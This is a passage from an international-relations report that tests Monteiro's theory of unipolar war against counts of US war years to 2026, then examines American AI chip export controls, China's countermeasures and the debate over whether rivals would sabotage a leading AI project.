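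Monteiro has a reasonable case for counting the years after 2001 as part of the war in Afghanistan, since American soldiers were still fighting in Kandahar in 2009. But his theory is about relations between states, so the count of interstate wars is a more relevant test. If he includes wars against insurgents after 1990, he also has to include them before 1990.

The 14 war years in his Cold War column match the Korean War (1950–53), the Soviet invasion of Hungary (1956) and the American war against North Vietnam (1965–73). Sarkees lists the Soviet war in Afghanistan as extra-state and dates it from February 1980 to February 1989. Counting it adds ten calendar years and raises the Cold War total to 24 great-power years at war, or 27 percent. None of these wars overlapped, so at least one superpower was at war in 24 of the 44 calendar years, or 55 percent, close to the 59 percent for unipolarity.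 Counting extra-state wars would also raise the multipolar figure, because Britain, France and Russia fought many colonial wars in the nineteenth century.

Comparing the United States before and after 1989 avoids averaging it with the Soviet Union. The United States was at war in 13 of the 44 Cold War years, or 30 percent. After 1989, that share fell to 18 percent if only wars between states count, but rose to 59 percent if the insurgencies count too. Under unipolarity, the United States therefore spent less time fighting governments, but its wars after a government had fallen were much longer.

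### The count to 2026

The list of interstate wars in the Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816* ends in 2007, and a related dataset on pairs of warring states ends in 2010. Extending the count past those years means applying the project's rules to later events. This report's narrow rule counts a calendar year if American forces fought another state in a war that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths within 12 months. The United States must also have either committed at least 1,000 troops to the fighting or lost 100.

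The war with Iran that began in February 2026 almost certainly qualifies. The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela a month earlier killed far too few people to qualify. The June 2025 strikes on Iran probably don't qualify either, because the American part lasted one night and Iran's military deaths in the whole 12-day war were probably below 1,000. Libya in 2011 is doubtful, since Libyan rebels did much of the fighting, and Monteiro left it off his list.

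The broad rule also counts extra-state wars. American troops stayed in Afghanistan until 2021, but Afghan forces gradually took over most of the fighting, so the rule needs an end date for that war. It uses 28 December 2014, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Periods of War and Dates of Recent Conflicts* gives as the official end of Operation Enduring Freedom, the original American mission.

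| Rule | Great-power years at war, 1946–1989 | 1990–2011 | 1990–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: wars against other states | 14 of 88 (16%) | 4 of 22 (18%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Broad: also wars against insurgents abroad | 24 of 88 (27%) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

Adding Libya and the June 2025 strikes would raise the narrow figure to seven years in 37, or 19 percent. Counting Afghanistan until the last troops left in 2021 would raise the broad figure to 65 percent. Whether to count the campaign against the Islamic State is also a judgment call, because the project does not treat the group as a state but Monteiro accepts that territory captured by a terrorist network can count as a minor power. Counting the years from 2014 to 2019, when the group held territory, would raise the narrow figure from 14 to 30 percent.

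If the United States returned to defensive dominance by 2012, as Monteiro's account implies, and kept to it until 2024, the extended count covers 24 defensive years (1990–2000 and 2012–2024). Under the narrow rule, those years include two new wars, or one every 12 years, compared with one every 15 years during the Cold War. One of the two is Kosovo, whose status as a defensive war is disputed. The number of defensive years is also uncertain, because American policy towards Iran after 2018 was partly offensive.

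### Whether the period was peaceful

In his 2012 review, Wohlforth objected that Monteiro had chosen almost the only measures that make the unipolar period look violent, and called them "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He wrote that the world was living through its most peaceful period since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century, whether judged by the number of wars, the number of people killed, the chance that any given state is at war, military spending relative to the economy or a person's chance of dying in organised violence.

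More recent data weaken the claim of record peace. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, counted 61 conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most in any year since 1946. Wars in Ukraine and in Ethiopia's Tigray region made 2022 the deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The count of conflicts exaggerates the change somewhat, because it includes any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year and there are many more states than in 1946. An individual's risk of dying in battle has still been lower in recent years than in the early Cold War. About 129,000 people died in battle in 2024, or 1.6 per 100,000 people worldwide, and the rate during the Korean War was many times higher.

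The increase since 2012 does little to support Monteiro's argument that a superpower's own wars give other states an opportunity to fight. American forces were not fighting in Ukraine or Tigray, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine six months after the last American troops left Afghanistan. The new figures weaken the idea that a single superpower keeps the peace everywhere, but they don't show that the superpower's wars caused the increase.

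Monteiro anticipated part of the objection in 2011. He accepted that recent wars might have killed fewer people but doubted that anyone could say how much of the decline was due to unipolarity, since the United States had also built an expensive military designed to limit casualties. That caution is fair, but it applies equally to his own figures, because the September 11 attacks and the decision to occupy two countries also affected how long the United States spent at war.

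His main reply is that he identifies causes of war and does not rank systems. He says so near the beginning of the 2011 article, and in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues he called comparisons between systems "futile" because wars are too rare to test them. Yet in the same article he ranks unipolarity as the most conflict-prone system. He also made a comparative claim in the roundtable when he said his theory helped explain why the last quarter century, about a tenth of American history, contained more than 30 percent of the country's wartime.

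Wohlforth argued that Monteiro cannot avoid comparison, because any claim about the effects of unipolarity implies that events would have gone differently with more great powers. Alliances with a great power might protect weak states, for instance, but they can also spread and prolong wars. Many scholars think Soviet-American rivalry made regional conflicts deadlier. Monteiro's theory can hold without the statistics, since a cause of war can be real even if other changes make war rarer overall. But it then supports the narrower conclusion that having one superpower creates some dangers of its own.

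The two also disagreed about the future. Monteiro expected significant conflict to continue as long as American power remained preponderant. Wohlforth thought the United States might learn restraint from Iraq, as it had turned to proxy wars and covert operations after Korea and Vietnam. Under the narrow rule, 18 years passed between the American exit from Vietnam and the Gulf War, and 23 between the invasion of Iraq and the 2026 war with Iran. These long pauses after costly wars fit Wohlforth's expectation better than they fit a steady pressure towards war, although the restraint evidently did not last either time.

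### The temptation of unchecked power

Christopher Layne agreed with Monteiro that a sole superpower fights often but gave a different reason. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, he described a "unipole's temptation". A state that knows it is far stronger than any other, and that none can restrain it, is "easily lured into overseas military adventures", especially when they seem safe and seem to require few resources. Layne pointed to American interventions in Panama, Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo, and argued that the United States had never before thought it had vital interests in any of these places except Panama.

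Such wars also build the reputation that, according to Layne, the superpower cares about. In 2005 Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that any country thinking of making mischief now had "a very recent, vivid example" of what the United States could do. The superpower also wants states such as Germany and Japan to rely on its protection instead of building nuclear weapons. In Layne's view, it fights in places of little value partly to make that protection believable.

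Monteiro answered that the temptation closely resembles his own account of offensive dominance, except that he specifies when a superpower will choose that strategy. He also objected to Layne's claim that the "very nature" of preponderance leads to war, because a cause that is always present cannot explain why the superpower fights more in some years than in others.

The criticism is only partly fair, because Layne's argument does include a factor that varies, which is how easy a war looks. It implies that easy victories should encourage further wars and hard wars should discourage them. The record fits this loosely. Few Americans died in the Gulf War and Kosovo, and the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq followed. After the hard occupation of Iraq, the United States went more than two decades without starting another war that clearly meets the narrow rule. It then attacked Iran eight months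 after bombing it with little loss, and less than two months after capturing Maduro. But September 11 is an obvious alternative explanation for the invasion of Afghanistan, and the order of events does not prove that the earlier successes encouraged officials.

The two explanations differ most clearly over whether a superpower will take a concession, as Monteiro expects, or prefer to display its strength, as Layne expects. The United States accepted Libya's disarmament in 2003, which supports Monteiro. The terms Bush set for Iraq's withdrawal in February 1991, and the attack on Iran two days after talks in February 2026, seem to fit Layne's explanation better. Neither case is conclusive, because a government may also reject an offer it does not expect the other side to honour. Internal records could distinguish these motives by showing whether officials doubted the offer or wanted war even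 if the offer was sound.

The choice of targets would provide another test. Monteiro's theory predicts that a defensive superpower will mainly fight states that are arming or have changed the status quo, while Layne's predicts attacks on weak states that have done neither. A researcher would need a list of all the states on bad terms with Washington, including those it left alone, drawn up without knowing which ones it attacked. The researcher would also have to lower the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, because it excludes the interventions in Panama, Haiti and Venezuela, which had no nuclear programmes and had seized no territory. A lower threshold would also add Cold War cases, such as the invasions of the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983, when the United States still had a rival superpower to restrain it.

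## Efforts to keep an AI lead since 2022 and how other states have responded

Since 2022, American governments have tried to keep a lead in AI mainly by controlling who can buy or use advanced computer chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of these chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Washington can therefore slow a rival's progress without using military force.

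### From the largest possible lead to licensed sales

The policy began when the United States decided to seek a larger lead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in important technologies. This "sliding scale" approach, as he called it, let competitors have better technology as American technology improved. For advanced chips, he said, the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

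Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to the best AI chips and to the equipment to make its own. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Chinese-owned factories making chips above set technical thresholds would face a "presumption of denial" when they applied for American tools. The bureau, which runs American export controls, said China used such chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance of its citizens.

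In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world with its AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen close allies would have had nearly unrestricted access to chips, about 120 other countries would have faced limits on how many they could buy, and China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would have stayed cut off. The rule would also have brought the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that store what an AI model has learned, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

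The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials complained that the rule would have given dozens of countries "second-tier status". But they still wanted a lead, and said their own measures would "maintain global AI dominance". That July, the White House published an AI Action Plan that began with President Trump's call to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan recommended tighter enforcement against rivals and exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

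American policy on sales to China has since moved in both directions.

| Date | American decision | Effect on Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the best AI chips and for chipmaking equipment | Lost access to Nvidia's best chips |
| October 2023 | Lowered the performance limits | Lost the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| April and July 2025 | Halted sales of the H20, a still weaker Nvidia chip, then allowed them | Lost the H20 for three months |
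| January 2026 | Offered case-by-case licences for the H200, a much stronger chip | Could apply for chips below Nvidia's newest generations |
| May 2026 | Confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences | Could not avoid the controls by buying through a unit in another country |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent them large amounts of computing power | Could lose remote access to the newest chips |

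As a condition of the H200 sales, exporters have to confirm that no banned user will gain access to the chips, even remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar chips from AMD, another American designer, to companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million.

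Few of these chips reached China. In July, a senior official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips.

The November rule addresses a gap in the earlier controls, which covered chip sales to Chinese companies but not the rental of computing power from someone else's data centre. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Online shops and social networks can still rent computing power for recommending products and posts. The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced.

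In early December 2026, Chinese companies could not legally buy the newest American chips. They had licences for older chips, but the chips were not arriving, and foreign data centres needed permission to serve Chinese companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further limits on the older chips were necessary. Members of Congress disagreed, and Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that some wanted the power to review chip licences themselves.

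### China's responses

China had been trying to make its own advanced chips since well before the controls, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for domestic production. The controls helped Chinese chipmakers find customers, because companies that could no longer count on getting Nvidia chips had a strong reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

Beijing has also limited chip imports itself. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese government approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, but most of the chips that each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside mainland China. By then domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market. Letting in more H200s would have given China more computing power sooner, so Beijing seems to have accepted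 slower progress in return for a domestic industry that Washington cannot cut off.

Other buyers evaded the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese companies, diverted Nvidia chips to China.

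Chinese developers have spread many of their models by releasing the weights for anyone to download. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models then available to the public. Foreign users can run such a model on their own chips, so a Chinese developer can win users abroad without the computing power to serve them all. Open-weight models also make it harder for Washington to use access to American models as leverage. But the developers also have commercial reasons to release weights, and many would probably have done so without the export controls.

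China's most effective countermeasure so far has been its control of critical minerals. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, missiles and some chipmaking equipment. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, and in April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths. That October it announced much wider controls that would have covered some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, China suspended the wider controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries.

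The exchange showed that China could make the United States give up a technology restriction. The recalcitrant minor powers in Monteiro's theory had no such leverage, except for Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz. The dispute remains open, and EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the leaders' November 2026 meeting produced no new agreement on rare earths.

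In October 2026 China proposed controls on its own AI exports. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including ones for large models, AI agents and computing clusters. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents built for national defence. According to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026), the draft could also restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

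Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry said the draft export restrictions did not target any country and cited the danger that attackers could use AI to generate malicious code. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, as would access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). These exemptions would let Chinese companies keep selling services abroad while the government gained more control over the technology they transfer.

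The draft is partly retaliation in kind, but it also suggests that Beijing now thinks it has AI technology worth protecting. Chinese analysts made that argument in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), saying that China once relied on imported technology but now exports it too. Global Times is a state newspaper, so the analysts it quotes probably stay close to the official view.

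### States between the two leaders

Most other governments have bargained for American chips instead of resisting the controls. The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example. In 2024 its leading AI company, G42, said it was removing Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in the company. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a plan for one of the world's largest AI data centre campuses in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia made a similar agreement, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

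In December 2025 the United States also started Pax Silica, a network of governments that promise to cooperate on supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to join. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. Such alignments can be flexible, since India also buys weapons and oil from Russia.

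The next American restriction covered Singapore even though it had joined. The November 2026 rule requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think traders there are more likely than traders elsewhere to divert chips to China. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporters report the sales, so the burden falls mostly on local and other foreign companies. The Commerce Department also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system.

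This pressure resembles the superpower's demands in Monteiro's theory, except that its targets are friendly states whose companies trade with both sides. These states have reason to comply, and Malaysia, for instance, began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. But a country that complied and then faced tighter rules has learned that cooperation does not guarantee access.

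Some governments want their own computing capacity. The European Union plans to raise €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and the Indian government subsidises access to tens of thousands of chips for local developers. Most of those chips still come from Nvidia, so these projects give governments more control over who uses the computers than over who supplies them. Huawei could offer an alternative, but it has trouble meeting demand in China, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies about the legal risks of using its AI chips.

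### How large the lead is

The size of the American lead depends on whether an analyst measures models, chips or use. For models, the most useful measure is how long a Chinese developer takes to match the best American model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

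Comparisons of user preferences make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index cited rankings from a site where people vote for the better of two answers. On that site, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Voters often choose between answers to ordinary questions that both models handle well, so their votes are weak evidence of how the models compare on the difficult work where a lead matters most. None of these measures includes unreleased models.

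The American lead in computing power is larger. By Epoch's count, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters in 2025, and China about 15 percent. Epoch could identify only a fraction of the world's clusters, and some may be secret, so the exact shares are uncertain. No comparable figure exists for military use, which the controls are meant to limit.

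The evidence that the controls widened the gap is strongest for chips. Huawei and its suppliers cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sold millions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. He had an interest in attracting sympathy and government support, but the admission was also awkward for a Chinese executive.

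The effect on models is much harder to see. Chinese models have stayed within about a year of American ones for most of the time since 2023, and the gap has not grown steadily. The controls may still have slowed China, which might otherwise have caught up. The early controls also had large gaps. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. Chinese developers can partly make up for a lack of chips by training on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this.

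Researchers have had more success measuring the costs of the controls than their effect on Chinese industry, because nobody can observe the same industry with and without them. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and their co-authors found in 2024 that American suppliers affected by earlier restrictions on sales to particular Chinese companies lost about $130 billion in market value. The study did not measure AI progress, but it shows why chip companies keep lobbying for permission to sell.

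### Whether a lead preserves the status quo

American officials usually describe their aim as defensive. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the congressional Select Committee on the CCP said the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". The United States already had that lead when the controls began, and it has taken no territory to keep it. China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so it was openly trying to change the ranking. By Monteiro's definitions, trying to stop that change is defensive dominance.

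Sullivan's account of American aims in the second half of Biden's presidency also sounds defensive. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the plan was to "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry so that it did not turn into conflict. But his 2022 speech was more ambitious because it called for the largest possible lead, and preserving the distribution of power requires only a lead about as large as the existing one. He also said in the speech that restrictions on Russia had shown how export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and gradually weaken their forces in battle.

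The October 2022 controls cut off sales of chips that Chinese companies had been buying legally for years. If the status quo is the trade that existed in September 2022, the United States changed it. The 2025 Action Plan went further by inviting other countries into an American alliance, which would change alignments. Both policies therefore have offensive elements.

A lead of constant length can also give the leader a growing advantage if AI progress speeds up. If the amount of useful work AI can do doubles every year, a country seven months ahead can do about 1.5 times as much as its rival. If the amount doubles every three months, a country seven months ahead can do about five times as much. To keep its advantage at 1.5 times, the leader would have to let its lead shrink to less than two months. A leader that insists on staying seven months ahead may believe it is preserving its position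 while its rival becomes weaker by comparison.

This calculation shows only that rank and power can diverge, because five times as much AI work does not mean five times as much power. Governments and armies take time to adopt new tools, and some problems need only a certain level of ability. China's nuclear weapons would still protect it from conquest unless AI helped an attacker find and destroy them. But a small lead could matter a great deal if it let one side do something the other could not defend against.

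The label therefore depends on what the leader is trying to hold constant. The 2022 policy fits offensive dominance better, because it aimed for the largest possible lead. Licensing H200 sales came closer to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected, since Nvidia had introduced two newer generations of chips by late 2026. Washington also had other motives for allowing sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, which would preserve their dependence rather than a balance between the two countries. The November 2026 rule tightened controls on newer chips but did not cancel the licences for older ones.

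In either form, the controls depart from defensive accommodation because they hold back part of a major power's economy. China's spending on domestic chips and its use of mineral controls broadly fit Monteiro's prediction that containment would provoke competition. But China's chip programme, like the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran, began before the pressure that is supposed to explain it.

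So far the resistance has been mainly economic and technical. After the November rule, the Chinese commerce ministry promised "countermeasures" if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They had agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Both governments evidently still expect to gain from trade and negotiation, and for now China's nuclear deterrent and valuable exports protect it. A state that expected to lose those protections would have less reason to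 limit its response to licences and tariffs.

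## Whether rivals would use force against an AI leader

China has answered American chip controls with controls of its own, and the two governments are still talking. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that this restraint would end if one country came close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected rivals to sabotage the leading project before it could give one country a monopoly of power. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

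### The argument for sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. Their main concern is automated research, in which thousands of AI systems could design their own successors without human help. A country that achieved this might turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. It could then develop weapons faster than others could respond, perhaps including some that would defeat a nuclear deterrent. Other governments could not trust it to hold back. They would also have to worry that it would lose control of its AI, which would endanger them even if its intentions were friendly.

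Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals also have the means to act. The leading projects need huge data centres that are hard to hide, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. A rival could start with covert interference and threaten to escalate if the project continued. A leader that expected this would slow down or negotiate.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three steps, with China as the rival. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. Second, it responds with attacks that delay American development by at least six months. Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts the chances of these steps at about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones happen, which gives the whole prediction a chance of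 about 25 percent.

The same figures imply a 42 percent chance that China would carry out damaging sabotage, and a 17 percent chance that it would do so without making the United States back down. These are guesses by one researcher, Delaney, who notes that the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. Still, by his estimates, sabotage is much more likely than the settlement it is supposed to bring about.

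### Whether the threat would restrain the leader

A threat works best when the other side knows what will trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. The leader could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Monteiro expects weak states to use such salami tactics against a superpower, but here the leader would be using them against its rivals.

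Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research would be a usable red line, and that vague lines can deter too. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, while a company can hand research over to its AI systems gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the spread of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of self-reinforcing progress. The leader might cross the line before the two sides had agreed where it was.

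In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage gives the leader little reason to stop, because it loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it. Hendrycks and Khoja make a more modest claim than the original one in reply, which is that the threat would still push the leader towards less alarming methods and make it spend money on protection. If sabotage might fail, the leader does better to carry on, unless the attack could lead to something worse than losing the project. In that case, the threat deters mainly through the danger of a wider war, a danger that MAIM is supposed to reduce.

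Critics also doubt that an attack would succeed. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the leader could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, and could respond to one by rebuilding its data centres or moving the work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting AI projects would take a lot of time and effort and make their developers less competitive. They may be right about today's data centres, but governments have the least reason to attack now, while the danger is still hypothetical. By the time a rival felt sure of the danger, the leader might have had years to prepare.

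Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that MAIM should be judged as pre-emption, not retaliation, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran, however, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They made the comparison in September 2025, three months after the first American strikes. Those strikes probably left Iran's most highly enriched uranium intact but out of inspectors' sight, and a much larger war followed. If the comparison is good, it suggests that sabotage can leave the attacker knowing less about a programme that still exists.

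Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the nuclear analogy. In his view, the Cold War superpowers avoided war with each other because neither could gain by striking first. A doctrine that makes first strikes normal would lead each side to watch the other's laboratories for a reason to attack. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### What an attack would be worth

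The earlier worked example showed why a superpower might attack a state that was catching up. The same method can show when a weaker state would attack a leader that was pulling away.

Suppose the rival gets 0.4 a year from its dispute with the leader, but will get only 0.05 a year from next year on if the leader's project succeeds. With the same yearly discount of 0.9, a fixed yearly amount starting next year is worth nine times that amount today. Stopping the project for good would save the rival 0.35 a year, which is worth 0.35 × 9 = 3.15 today. An attack that only delayed the project by a year would save the rival 0.35 once, a year from now, which is worth 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315 today.

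Suppose the attack has an even chance of working, and the leader might retaliate, which could lead to a war that destroys the rival's government. The government counts its destruction as a loss of 20, five times the value of keeping its present share forever.

| What the attack would achieve | Value if it works | Value at an even chance | Highest chance of a ruinous war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
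| Delay the project by one year | 0.315 | 0.16 | 0.8% |
| Delay it by five years | 1.29 | 0.65 | 3.2% |
| Stop it for good | 3.15 | 1.58 | 7.9% |
| Stop it for good, when the leader might otherwise overthrow the rival's government | 7.15 | 3.58 | 17.9% |

In the last row, the rival sees a one-in-five chance that a successful leader would overthrow its government. Preventing that adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 to the value of stopping the project.

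A rival in this position would reject open military strikes unless it thought they could end the project or set it back by many years. It might accept covert sabotage for a short delay if it was nearly certain that the leader would not respond with war. Delaney similarly ranks cyberattacks as the most likely kind of attack and nuclear strikes among the least likely. Repeating a small attack every year would not help the rival, because it would have to accept the risk each time.

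The rival must also believe that the project will succeed. If it puts the chance of success at 30 percent, every value in the table falls to less than a third. In the earlier example, a small suspicion was enough to start a war because the superpower had little to lose by fighting. A rival facing a leader with nuclear weapons has reason to wait if it doubts that the project will succeed.

### How this differs from the earlier wars

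In 1991, 1999 and 2001, the United States attacked much weaker states to reverse or stop their actions. It attacked Iran to keep a weaker state from catching up. Under MAIM, the weaker side would instead attack to keep the stronger one from extending its lead.

| | Wars of 1991, 1999 and 2001 | Sabotage of a leading AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The superpower and its allies | A weaker state, probably with nuclear weapons |
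| Target | A state without nuclear weapons | The leading state, which has them |
| Purpose | Reverse or end something the target had done | Avoid a loss that has not happened yet |
| Worst likely response | Limited military losses, or terrorism | Nuclear war |

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a closer precedent, because Japan was the weaker side and expected its position to get worse. The United States had also embargoed oil, which Japan badly needed. But China has its own chip industry and a nuclear deterrent, so it can wait longer than Japan could.

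Analysts also disagree about whether sabotage would be offensive or defensive. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would preserve some balance of power. They have a point by Monteiro's definitions, since the saboteur would be defending the existing distribution of power against a leader that was changing it. Wildeford and Delaney accept that MAIM would lock in the current balance, but note that the United States may not want that.

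Russia may be more likely than China to attack an AI leader. China trails by months and can hope to catch up or to steal the leader's models, while Russia has little prospect of building a competitive AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. Russia's large nuclear arsenal would make its threats hard to dismiss, but it also gives Russia a reason to feel safe without attacking.

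The leader might be the one to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. They judged war unlikely overall, but thought a state was more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

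That finding is closer to Monteiro's arming route than to MAIM. A leader with AGI would face a rival that was catching up and could not credibly promise to stop. The leader would probably also expect its new capabilities to make its own attack easier and more effective than an attack by the rival would have been a year earlier. The risk is greatest if the leader believes its monopoly will last once it has stopped the rival. An attack achieves less if spies can steal the technology anyway.

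Clark (2025) discusses the RAND researchers' revised paper in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. According to the paper, four things affect the danger of an attack: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The danger is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect the country that gets it first to stay ahead.

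Much therefore depends on what leaders believe. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran exercises in which participants advised the American government after the development of an AGI. Participants who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, too fast for the government's normal procedures. An exercise is weak evidence of what a president would do, and an aggressive response need not mean an attack, but the result fits the theory. Clark concludes from it that teaching officials how powerful AI may become could make war more likely.

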